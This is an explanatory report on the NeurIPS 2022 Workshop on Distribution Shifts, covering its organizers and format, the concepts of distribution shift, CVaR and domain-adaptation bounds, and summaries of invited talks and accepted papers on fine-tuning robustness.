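# The NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Distribution Shifts

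## The workshop and what changed from 2021

The NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Distribution Shifts (DistShift) was a one-day research meeting at the New Orleans Convention Center on Saturday 3 December 2022. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest yearly conferences in machine learning, and its programme includes specialist workshops that outside teams propose and run. This one dealt with the practical problem of models that are trained on one body of data and work much worse on another. According to the NeurIPS (2022) workshop website, the organizers invited six speakers and accepted 96 papers.

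The 2022 workshop was the second DistShift workshop. The first took place online on 13 December 2021, under the same subtitle, "Connecting Methods and Applications". The team and the format changed a good deal between the two, but the stated subject hardly changed. Large pretrained models did not become a focus of the call for papers until 2023.

### The basic terms

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers train a model on and the data people later use it on. The organizers' example was a model that fails on patients from a different hospital. A model trained to find pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays, for instance, learns whatever in those images correlates with the diagnosis, which may include the make of the scanner or the age of the patients. Some of those cues stop working at another hospital with a different scanner and younger patients.

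Each example is an input x with a label y. Training examples come from a distribution P_train(x, y) and later examples from P_use(x, y). A shift is a difference between these two distributions. Several accepted papers have narrower terms in their titles. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation from input to label stays the same. Under label shift, the labels become more or less frequent while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between input and label.

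Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. This average includes no data from other hospitals, so researchers report both in-distribution accuracy, on test data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy, on test data unlike it.

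A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one city. Suppose a team trains a model by ERM on 900 patients from hospital A and 100 from hospital B, and the model is correct for 95% of new patients at A and 70% at B. If new patients arrive in the same nine-to-one mix, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If half come from each hospital, it falls to 82.5%, even though only the mix has changed. This is a subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of groups that are all present in the training data. The usual measure for it is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 70% here. This measure is useful because overall accuracy cannot fall below it for any mix of A and B, as long as the accuracy within each hospital stays the same.

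Now the team takes the model to hospital C, which supplied no training data. The model's accuracy at A and B no longer guarantees a minimum, so accuracy at C could be 90% or 50%. Domain generalization means training on several domains so that a model works on one it has never seen. Any method for it must assume that C has something in common with A and B, for instance that some relation between image and diagnosis holds at every hospital. If hospital C provides X-rays beforehand, usually without diagnoses, the team can adjust the model to them, and the task becomes domain adaptation.

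Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called the superquantile, can be used when nobody knows which group a patient belongs to. It is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Among 1,000 new patients in the original mix, the model makes 45 errors at A and 30 at B. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0, the average loss is 0.075. The worst tenth of cases consists of those 75 errors and 25 correct answers, so the CVaR is 0.75. No group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients can have a higher average loss than that. This bound is loose here because hospital B's average loss is 0.30.

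Developers now build most large models by first training them on large, general data (pretraining), then training them further on data for one task (fine-tuning). A foundation model is a large pretrained model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

### Organizers and format

The emailed NeurIPS (2021) call lists nine organizers for the 2021 workshop. Four of them also organized the 2022 workshop: Shiori Sagawa (Stanford), Pang Wei Koh (who had moved from Stanford to the University of Washington and Google), Fanny Yang (ETH Zurich) and Hongseok Namkoong (Columbia). Jiashi Feng, Kate Saenko, Percy Liang, Sarah Bird and Sergey Levine did not return. The emailed NeurIPS (2022) call lists six new organizers, bringing the total to ten: Becca Roelofs and Jacob Eisenstein (Google), Chelsea Finn and Yoonho Lee (Stanford), Masashi Sugiyama (RIKEN and the University of Tokyo) and Jonas Peters (University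 of Copenhagen).

New organizers Finn, Sugiyama and Peters had all been invited speakers in 2021. Finn spoke on invariance, Sugiyama on importance weighting (giving some training examples more weight so that the sample resembles the target data), and Peters on statistical testing. The departing organizers also stayed involved. Liang co-authored two papers accepted in 2022 and Levine one (NeurIPS, 2022), and Saenko returned as an invited speaker in 2023. The workshop drew on a fairly tight group of researchers, and its continuity owes as much to that group as to the four people who stayed on the committee.

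The workshop's format changed more than the people involved. In 2021 the talks ran on the conference's virtual site, and the posters were shown in three rooms on GatherTown, a service where participants move avatars around a virtual floor plan and talk by video to people nearby. The 2022 workshop was held in person. Authors who could not travel sent a short recorded video, and a Zoom session for remote posters ran alongside the one in the hall. The times and numbers below come from the 2022 programme and the programme NeurIPS published for 2021.

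| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Online | New Orleans |
| Accepted papers | 85 | 96 |
| Invited talks, 25 minutes each | 7 | 6 |
| Spotlight talks on accepted papers, 10 minutes each | 4 | 6 |
| Discussion | Three talks between speakers and a closing panel, 130 minutes in all | One panel, 45 minutes |
| Poster session | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |

For readers who want to know what participants thought of each other's work, the most important change from 2021 was the loss of discussion time. In 2021 all the invited speakers in each block held a discussion after their talks, and a separate hour-long panel on future directions closed the day. In 2022 the only panel took place in the late morning, before three of the six invited talks. Erin Hartman, a political scientist at Berkeley who gave a talk that afternoon, and Pradeep Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon were the only invited speakers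 on it. The recorded programme therefore has no session in which the linguist or the ecologists responded to the people who design methods, which is odd for a workshop with "connecting" in its subtitle. Some of that discussion presumably happened during coffee breaks and at the posters.

The workshop seems to have dropped its mentorship programme after 2021. The NeurIPS (2021) submission rules encouraged junior authors to join the programme, which paired people who had at most one accepted paper in machine-learning conference proceedings with more experienced researchers. The mentors commented on the submission and gave career advice. The programme does not appear in the NeurIPS (2022) rules, which are otherwise nearly identical, or in the NeurIPS (2023) rules.

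The other rules were the same as in 2021. Submissions had four pages of content, with a fifth allowed in the final version, and reviewers did not know who had written them. The workshop published no official proceedings, and authors could submit work that was also under review at a larger conference. Many of the 96 papers are therefore best read as short early reports.

### Did the emphasis change?

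The emphasis of the organizers' call for papers barely changed from 2021 to 2022. The text on the 2022 website repeats the text on the 2021 website, *Connecting Methods and Applications*, nearly word for word, including the hospital example. In both years the organizers asked for examples of real-world shifts, methods, empirical or theoretical accounts of how shifts behave, and benchmarks. They assured people from applied fields that a careful description of a shift was welcome without a new algorithm. They listed domain generalization, domain adaptation and subpopulation shifts as relevant settings, and singled out subpopulation shifts as underrepresented in existing benchmarks. Pretraining and fine-tuning appear in neither call. The 2022 email version is shorter than the website's text and adds two examples, molecules with different scaffolds (core structures) and images from different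 cameras.

The titles of the accepted papers give a rough idea of what the workshop received, which may differ from what the organizers hoped for in their call. Each paper counts once in the table, although the programme lists spotlight papers twice. Capital letters and hyphens make no difference, so "pre-training", "pretrained" and "finetuning" all count.

| Words in the title | 2021 (85 papers) | 2022 (96 papers) |
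|---|---|---|
| Any form of "pretrain" or "fine-tune" | 6 (7.1%) | 4 (4.2%) |
| "Domain generaliz-" | 6 (7.1%) | 7 (7.3%) |
| "Domain adapt-" | 4 (4.7%) | 4 (4.2%) |
| "Group", including "subgroup" | 5 (5.9%) | 3 (3.1%) |
| "Subpopulation" | 0 | 0 |

The share of pretraining titles fell in 2022, so these numbers don't support the idea that the papers had swung toward pretraining. But the fall is weak evidence of any change, because three more such titles in 2022 would have turned it into a rise. The drop for "group" is equally weak evidence.

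Titles are a crude measure. The count misses a 2021 paper on "Foundation Models on Review Classification" and a 2022 paper on combining the weights of "Strong Zero-Shot Models" (models that can do a task without being trained for it), though both are about pretrained models. The four titles counted for 2022 also include one that challenges the use of such models, *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*. Starting from a pretrained network was by then so routine in image and language work that many authors would have had no reason to mention it in a title. The zero for "subpopulation" is also misleading, because researchers who work on the problem tend to write "group robustness" or "spurious correlations" (features that correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere). Still, the organizers had asked for benchmarks on subpopulation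 shift, and only one title across the two years contains both "benchmark" and "group", that of a 2022 paper on predicting hand grasps.

The list of invited speakers shows a somewhat clearer change, a shift toward applications. Four of the six speakers in 2022 came from biogeochemistry, sociolinguistics, political science, and the monitoring of wildlife and trees. By the same loose standard, three of the seven in 2021 count as applied: Ernest Mwebaze on AI for social good, Suchi Saria on health care, and Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician who works on education experiments. The categories are debatable and the numbers are tiny, but they give little sign that the workshop was becoming a meeting about foundation models.

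### The 2023 workshop and afterwards

The change came a year later with the third workshop, held in New Orleans on 15 December 2023 and subtitled "New Frontiers with Foundation Models". On the NeurIPS (2023) workshop website, the organizers kept their opening paragraph about hospitals and demographics, then listed new questions under the headings of empirical trends, pretraining, adaptation and generation.

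The organizers started from results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. Fine-tuned foundation models had the best scores on several of these datasets, but a substantial gap remained between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. The organizers asked whether the gains came from the variety of the pretraining data, the size of the model, or something else. They also noted that adapting a foundation model to a specialized task, such as medical text, often requires fine-tuning, which earlier work had found can remove some of the robustness that made the model attractive. Finally, they asked what happens in generation when a user's prompt is of a kind that was rare in the training data.

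Foundation models change the problem as well as the tools. In the 2021 and 2022 calls, a shift was a difference between one training set and the data a model was later used on. With a foundation model there are two gaps, one between the general pretraining data and the task data, and another between the task data and the data seen in use. The organizers even described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, as an attempt to address the gap between pretraining and use.

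Like the call, the spotlight talks shifted toward foundation models in 2023. Four of the six talks that year had language models or CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, in their titles, compared with none of the four in 2021 or the six in 2022. In the emailed NeurIPS (2023) call, the organizers still invited work that did not involve foundation models. The committee was mostly the same as in 2022, but Finn and Peters had left, and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, a panelist in 2021, had joined.

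DistShift has not met at NeurIPS since 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the 56 workshops accepted from 204 proposals, and DistShift is not among them. The list omits rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether the team applied for a fourth edition. Two of the accepted workshops, one on fine-tuning and another on adaptive foundation models, cover parts of DistShift's 2023 agenda.

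Neither the NeurIPS list of 2025 workshops in San Diego nor the NeurIPS (2025) list for Mexico City includes DistShift. The most similar workshop was NeurIPS's *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* (2025) in San Diego, which covered distribution shift along with attempts to jailbreak chatbots and users who game algorithms. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for December 2026 in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and DistShift is not among them. Several concern models that keep learning after release, and one in Paris is about training language models further "in Changing Environments".

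The older framing was still in use outside NeurIPS in December 2024, when IEEE BigData, a data-engineering conference in Washington, hosted *The 1st Workshop on Robust Machine Learning for Distribution Shifts (RobustMLDS’24)* (2024). The workshop focused on image-recognition systems that fail on out-of-distribution data, and it named covariate, label and concept shift as the causes.

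## Invited talks and the panel

Two of the six invited talks in 2022 were about methods. Mingsheng Long of Tsinghua University spoke on domain adaptation, and Pradeep Ravikumar on conditional value at risk (CVaR). Long's slides are still available in full. For the other five talks, the workshop's pages have a title, a speaker biography and, in some cases, a video.

### Long's bound on target error

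The source, P, is the domain with labeled data, and the target, Q, is the domain with only unlabeled data. Long (2022) began *Domain Adaptation* by asking whether a team can control the error on the target using only what it can observe.

Write ε_P(h) and ε_Q(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on the source and on the target. Of all the classifiers the team could train, let h* be the one with the smallest total ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*). That total is the ideal joint error. Next, let ε_P(h, h*) be the share of source cases on which h and h* disagree, and ε_Q(h, h*) the share of target cases. The gap between these two shares is the disparity difference. The bound is then

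ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + [ε_P(h*) + ε_Q(h*)] + |ε_P(h, h*) − ε_Q(h, h*)|

If h is wrong on a target case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_Q(h*) + ε_Q(h, h*). Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus the disparity difference. If h and h* disagree on a source case, at least one is wrong, so ε_P(h, h*) ≤ ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

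Suppose h is wrong for 5% of patients at the source hospital, while h* is wrong for 1% there and 3% at the target hospital, so the ideal joint error is 0.04. If h and h* disagree on 6% of source patients and 16% of target patients, the disparity difference is 0.10, and the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.19.

The team can estimate only the first of these terms directly, because finding h* requires target labels. Measuring how often two known classifiers disagree requires no labels, so the classic theory replaces h and h* with the worst case, the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains.

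### From the bound to adversarial training

Searching over all pairs is impractical, and this is where a domain discriminator comes in, a network that guesses which domain an input came from. Any pair of classifiers divides the inputs into those on which they agree and those on which they disagree. If disagreement is much more common at the target hospital, that division is itself a passable guess about where an X-ray was taken. So a discriminator flexible enough to represent every such division limits how bad the worst pair can be. If the best discriminator recognizes 55% of source images and 55% of target images, no pair can have a gap above 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. (Long's slide omits the −1, which makes the bound looser but doesn't change what training should minimize.)

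The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a 2016 method, builds this into training. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. One network uses these numbers to predict the diagnosis, and the discriminator uses them to predict the hospital. The extractor is trained to make the diagnoses accurate on source data while making the discriminator fail. A "gradient reversal layer" does this by passing the features forward unchanged and flipping the sign of the discriminator's training signal on the way back. If training succeeds, the source error is low and the discriminator does no better than chance, so two of the three terms in the bound are small.

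Long's own work tightens the disparity term. The worst pair may consist of two terrible classifiers that nobody would use, which makes the bound needlessly large. His "disparity discrepancy" fixes one of the pair as the model in training and searches only for the other. Margin disparity discrepancy (MDD) extends this to many classes and takes the model's confidence into account. A later, localized version searches only among classifiers with low source error. Long reported these scores, in percent:

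| Task | No adaptation | DANN | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: 12 transfers between clip art, paintings, photos and sketches | 43.3 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet photos to ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions) | 35.6 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet photos to sketches | 54.9 | 56.5 | 62.4 |
| Emotions in text: 6 transfers | 44.4 | 44.4 | 53.2 |
| Human activity from sensor data: 8 transfers | 78.2 | 91.9 | 94.3 |

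The gains are large for some tasks, but DANN brought no average improvement on text, and in one of the six text transfers it lowered the score from 45.4 to 38.3. Long also presented TLLib, his group's open-source library of these methods and datasets. He wrote that the methods still do not work on WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and attributed this to the number of domains, the natural shifts and the harder tasks. Most of the image results in the table concern a change of style, such as photo to sketch, which is quite different from a change of hospital.

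### When matching the features does harm

The bound is only useful if the ideal joint error is small, which Long listed as an assumption. Adversarial training can violate this assumption because the extractor changes the features that h* has to use, and there may no longer be a classifier that does well on both domains.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain, so the ideal joint error is 0. If the extractor adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator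 can tell them apart. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%.

Matching also causes errors when a label is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose 10% of patients at the source hospital have pneumonia and 30% at the target hospital. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patients at both. If it flags 10%, it misses at least 20% of all patients at the target. If it flags 30%, at least 20% of all patients at the source are false alarms. Rates in between cause some of each error, and the two hospitals' error rates still add up to at least 0.20. Zhao and colleagues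 proved a general lower bound on this sum, but it is only about 0.02 in this example, so the harm can be much greater than the theorem guarantees. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features while minimizing source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

Zhao and colleagues observed this effect when they trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images. Target accuracy rose within about ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. Without target labels, a team couldn't directly tell when target accuracy had peaked.

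### Ravikumar and the promise of CVaR

*The promises and pitfalls of CVAR* (Ravikumar, 2022), a 25-minute talk, is available as a video without an abstract. Ravikumar's group at Carnegie Mellon had by then published several papers on CVaR, which contain good arguments both for and against it, but it is unclear how many of these he covered in the talk.

Write α for the worst fraction of cases that CVaR averages over. Take ten patients, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with 0.9 and one with 2.1. The mean loss is 0.38. The worst fifth consists of the last two patients, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is (0.9 + 2.1)/2 = 1.5. An equivalent formula is more convenient for training:

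CVaR_α = min over t of { t + (1/α) × average of max(loss − t, 0) }

With t = 0.9, only the last patient exceeds the threshold, by 1.2, so the average excess over ten patients is 0.12, and 0.9 + 5 × 0.12 = 1.5. The formula needs no sorting, so a computer can adjust the model and the threshold t together.

A second model with a loss of 0.5 for every patient would be worse than the first under ERM, because 0.5 is more than 0.38, but better under CVaR, because 0.5 is less than 1.5.

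CVaR is promising because it limits the loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. A hospital with no record of its patients' ethnicity could train a model with CVaR to limit the loss of every ethnic group of at least that size.

### Outliers

Bad data tend to have high losses, so they fall in the tail. Suppose the loss of 2.1 belongs to a healthy patient recorded as sick. In ordinary training that record has a tenth of the weight, but under CVaR at one fifth it has half. In *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), Ravikumar's group tested this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, CVaR did worse than ERM, and its accuracy swung up and down during training. The group then removed the 1,000 records that ERM fitted worst, and CVaR became stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels,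 CVaR deteriorated badly again, while ERM was hardly affected.

Their remedy, DORO, drops a small share of the highest losses in each batch and computes the CVaR on the rest. Dropping the 2.1 in the example cuts the CVaR from 1.5 to 0.54. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA (blond hair in photos of faces) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
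| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Plain CVaR clearly helped on only one of the three datasets, and there it lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. DORO did better on all three, but I would not read the table as a success for training without group labels, because the researchers used those labels to choose among the trained models. They tried to choose without the labels, found no satisfactory way, and left the question open. The best α on CelebA was around 0.25, but the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover it at that setting.

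A deeper problem with filtering is that a high loss may come from a recording error or from a patient in a rare group, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data.

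### Right-or-wrong losses and models that fit everything

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed that if each prediction counts as 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the CVaR of any deterministic classifier is its error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. The model with the fewest errors therefore always has the lowest CVaR, so CVaR adds nothing to ordinary accuracy. The earlier hospital model would have the same CVaR whichever patients its 75 errors fell on. This is consistent with the CelebA result, because worst-group accuracy does depend on who the errors fall on.

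The paper's solution is to randomize. If five models are each 90% accurate and, for each patient, at least four are right, then picking one at random for each prediction keeps average accuracy at 90% but limits every patient's chance of error to 20%. The CVaR at one tenth falls from 1 to 0.2. Ravikumar's group trained such collections by giving more weight to the cases that earlier models got wrong, and achieved lower CVaR than ERM on four datasets. An obvious drawback they noted is that someone refused a credit card by a randomized model can keep applying until it approves them.

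The third pitfall is that a large model, with more parameters than training examples, can often fit all of them perfectly. Every training loss is then zero, including those of the worst tenth, so CVaR has nothing to improve. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a stronger result for linear models with squared loss. Each training step changes the model's parameters by a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at the same model as ERM. In their test on six images of digits, five zeros and a one, ERM and two reweighting methods converged to the same parameters.

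They extended the result to very wide neural networks, provided that every example's weight settles at a positive value. Plain CVaR need not meet that condition, since it gives no weight to examples outside the tail. The result also doesn't apply if training stops early or if a penalty on the parameters is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Since the workshop, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Manupriya and colleagues, 2026) has made the limits of CVaR more exact for heavy-tailed losses, where rare losses can be enormous. Its bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1/α, where α is the fraction of worst cases being averaged, so the bound is twenty times as large for the worst twentieth of cases as for the average over all cases. If the losses have finite variance, four times as much data halves the bound. With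 heavier tails, halving it can take eight times as much data or more, and no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

They also constructed an example in which one of two models is clearly better in the whole population, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse their ranking on the sample. The chance of this shrinks slowly as the sample grows. A tiny change in the data can also move the threshold t a long way if few losses lie near it, as in the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 in the ten-patient example. Mulumudi and colleagues designed a more robust estimator, but it is not practical for models with many parameters.

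### Four talks from applied fields

Long's methods need unlabeled target data, and CVaR needs the neglected group to be in the training set. Markus Reichstein of the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry spoke on "Machine-learning, distribution shifts and extrapolation in the Earth System", where neither may be available. For example, a model of how forests respond to heat learns from past years, and reweighting those years can't produce one hotter than all of them. Reichstein's biography on the NeurIPS workshop website describes an approach that combines machine learning with classical models and theoretical knowledge. This could help with extrapolation because a physical law such as the conservation of water still holds in a hotter climate, whereas a correlation in past data may not.

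Erin Hartman spoke about external validity, or whether an experiment's result holds elsewhere. In her biography she describes her work as generalizing beyond the "units, treatments, outcomes, and contexts" of the original experiment. For example, in a trial where canvassers knock on doors to raise turnout, the units are the voters, who may be younger than voters elsewhere. The treatment may change if a campaign sends text messages instead. The outcome may change if the trial recorded whether people said they would vote but the campaign cares whether they did. The context may change if the trial took place in a quiet local election.

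Reweighting handles a change of units fairly well. If canvassing raises turnout by 6 points among younger voters and 2 among older ones, the average effect in a trial with equal numbers of each is 4 points. In a district where 80% of voters are older, the expected effect is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 points. This assumes that the effect within each age group is the same in both places, and a new treatment or context puts that assumption in doubt. Hartman's list is useful to machine-learning researchers because they mostly describe shifts in inputs and labels, while the list also includes shifts in the action under study.

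Alicia Beckford Wassink, who directs the Sociolinguistics Laboratory at the University of Washington, gave "a sociolinguistically-informed analysis" of errors in automatic speech recognition. Dialects are a natural case of subpopulation shift, since a recognizer may be trained on much more speech from one dialect than from another. A linguist can help explain the resulting errors. For example, speakers of several English dialects often drop the final consonant of "cold", which a recognizer may then transcribe as "coal". Knowing that this is a regular feature of the dialect helps developers predict similar errors with "told" and "hold" and decide which recordings to collect.

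Sara Beery, then a visiting researcher at Google, spoke on mapping the urban forest. Her project covered trees in cities across North America, and her biography lists the difficulties of such work: strong correlations in space and time, imperfect data, categories that look alike, and many rare categories. A fair test has to hold out whole cities because neighboring trees often belong to the same species and appear in the same light. A model trained on half the trees on a street will therefore score higher on the other half than it would in a new city.

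One of the WILDS datasets on Long's slide comes from Beery's earlier work on wildlife. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, with each camera as a domain. Long's remark that adaptation methods did not yet work on WILDS therefore applied to a collection Beery had helped to build.

### The panel

The panelists were Hartman, Ravikumar, Behnam Neyshabur of Google Research, whose main interest was reasoning in large language models, and David Sontag of MIT, who works on machine learning for health care. Hongseok Namkoong, one of the organizers, moderated. NeurIPS lists a video of the discussion, but a search found no transcript or written account of it.

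## Accepted papers on pretraining, fine-tuning and training data

Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model more accurate on data like the new training data but less accurate on data unlike it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues raised this problem at the 2021 workshop in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, and several of the 2022 papers addressed it. Two of the 2022 organizers, Namkoong and Roelofs, co-wrote the 2021 paper.

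### Averaging old and new weights

CLIP can classify photographs without further training by picking the caption that fits best. Used this way, it correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and averaged 73.3% on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and paintings. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised the ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%. Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in the training settings could greatly affect accuracy under shift, and that ImageNet accuracy alone was not enough to identify the best settings.

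Their remedy is to keep the original weights θ₀, fine-tune as usual to get θ₁, and then use the average

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. It scored 4 to 6 points higher than earlier methods on the shifted sets and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet. On the wildlife photographs in WILDS, it scored 6.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model.

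It is surprising that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks works, because averaging two separately trained networks usually produces one no better than an untrained network. But the fine-tuned network starts from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues did not fully explain why.

Two papers from 2026 support the method for images. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, equal averaging raised a fine-tuned bird classifier's score on held-out categories from 71.6% to 82.3% without lowering its score on the birds in its training set. On another measure, the held-out gain was only 1.4 points. *Losing the name before the box* reports recoveries of 6.28 and 2.74 points for object detectors that had become worse at finding objects outside their narrow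 training vocabulary.

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a project on speech recognition, found that averaging back toward the base model was an unnecessary precaution. The researchers had earlier averaged two fine-tuned models without the base model. The averaged model had a word error rate of 8.71% on a Turkish test, between the two models' individual rates of 7.95% and 9.18%.

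In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) froze a pretrained model, trained several small add-on networks with different settings, and averaged their outputs. The average was more accurate and more robust than any single add-on. Averaging also reduces the need to search for good settings, which is hard with few labeled examples.

### Training the last layer first

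*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains the damage with a theory of feature distortion, which a model with a single feature can illustrate. The feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the prediction is v times the feature, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. Suppose the correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data.

Training only the last layer moves v from 0 to 2, which is right for every input. Training everything at once moves b₁ too. With very small steps, training stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But b₂ is still 1, because its training signal is multiplied by x₂, which is 0 in the training data, so for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2. *FACT* (2026) briefly derives the general result for linear models that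 full fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in every direction absent from the training data.

This suggests training the last layer first and then all layers. Once the last layer fits well, the remaining errors are small and the features move less. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, a workshop poster that they later expanded, tested what this protects. Besides ordinary accuracy, they measured accuracy under attack, when someone makes tiny changes to an image to mislead the model. The scores are in percent:

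| Test | Last layer only | All layers | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 |
| Living17, new subtypes of animals | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small photos to similar collections | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| DomainNet, under attack | 17.7 | 41.6 | 19.3 |
| Living17, under attack | 23.5 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

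The two-step method had the best average rank for accuracy, both in and out of distribution. The large gap on DomainNet probably overstates the role of distortion, because full fine-tuning also did badly on new sketches, at 76.1% against 89.9% for the two-step method. The Living17 result is unsurprising, since the pretrained network had been trained on ImageNet, which contains the Living17 images.

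The two-step method did not reliably protect other properties. Full fine-tuning ranked better for accuracy under attack and for out-of-distribution calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning also separated ordinary images from unrelated ones perfectly, while the two-step method scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Trivedi and colleagues attributed part of this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest cue. For training, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit that matched its label 95% of the time. They tested on photographs from another collection, joined to random digits. Full fine-tuning scored 60.2%, last-layer training 79.1% and the two-step method 84.2%. When the digit always matched in training, the scores fell to 27.0%, 77.0% and 75.5%, so the two-step method no longer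 beat last-layer training.

They then made the last-layer step harder, for example by perturbing the features during training. This raised out-of-distribution accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0% but made little difference on the other two datasets.

*Proxy-FDA* (2025) still lists the two-step method and model averaging as common remedies for damage from fine-tuning. But the last layer can be a good starting point only if the pretrained features suit the task. In the medical-imaging experiments of *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), last-layer training scored lowest of all the strategies, with an AUC of 59.5%, where 50% is chance.

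### Surgical fine-tuning

The methods so far prepare a model for data the team has not seen. In another poster, *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead assumed that the team has a small labeled sample of the target data. Their method updates one block of neighboring layers and freezes the rest. They found that the best block to update depends on what has changed in the data, whereas the usual advice was to update the last layers.

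If the images are blurred, the early layers that process pixels need to change, while later layers can go on combining shapes as before. If the same shapes now have different labels, only the last layer needs to change. New subtypes of a familiar category fall in between. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained on a large source dataset, tuned each block separately on the target sample, and chose the best block with held-out target data. Target accuracy, in percent, was:

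| What changed | Best block | Dataset | All layers | One block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | First | CIFAR-C | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| | | ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Subtypes | Middle | Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| | | Entity-30 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Labels or their link to a misleading cue | Last layer | CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| | | Waterbirds | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| | | CelebA | 82.2 | 86.2 |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-Flip, which artificially reverses the numbering of the labels. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so the background is a misleading cue. The gain on Living-17 is smaller than its standard error. Results on two WILDS datasets give more realistic support. On tissue slides from different hospitals, where staining and lighting vary, tuning only the first layer gave 95.6%, against 92.3% for all layers. On satellite images, tuning the last three blocks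 gave 44.9%, against 38.9% for all layers.

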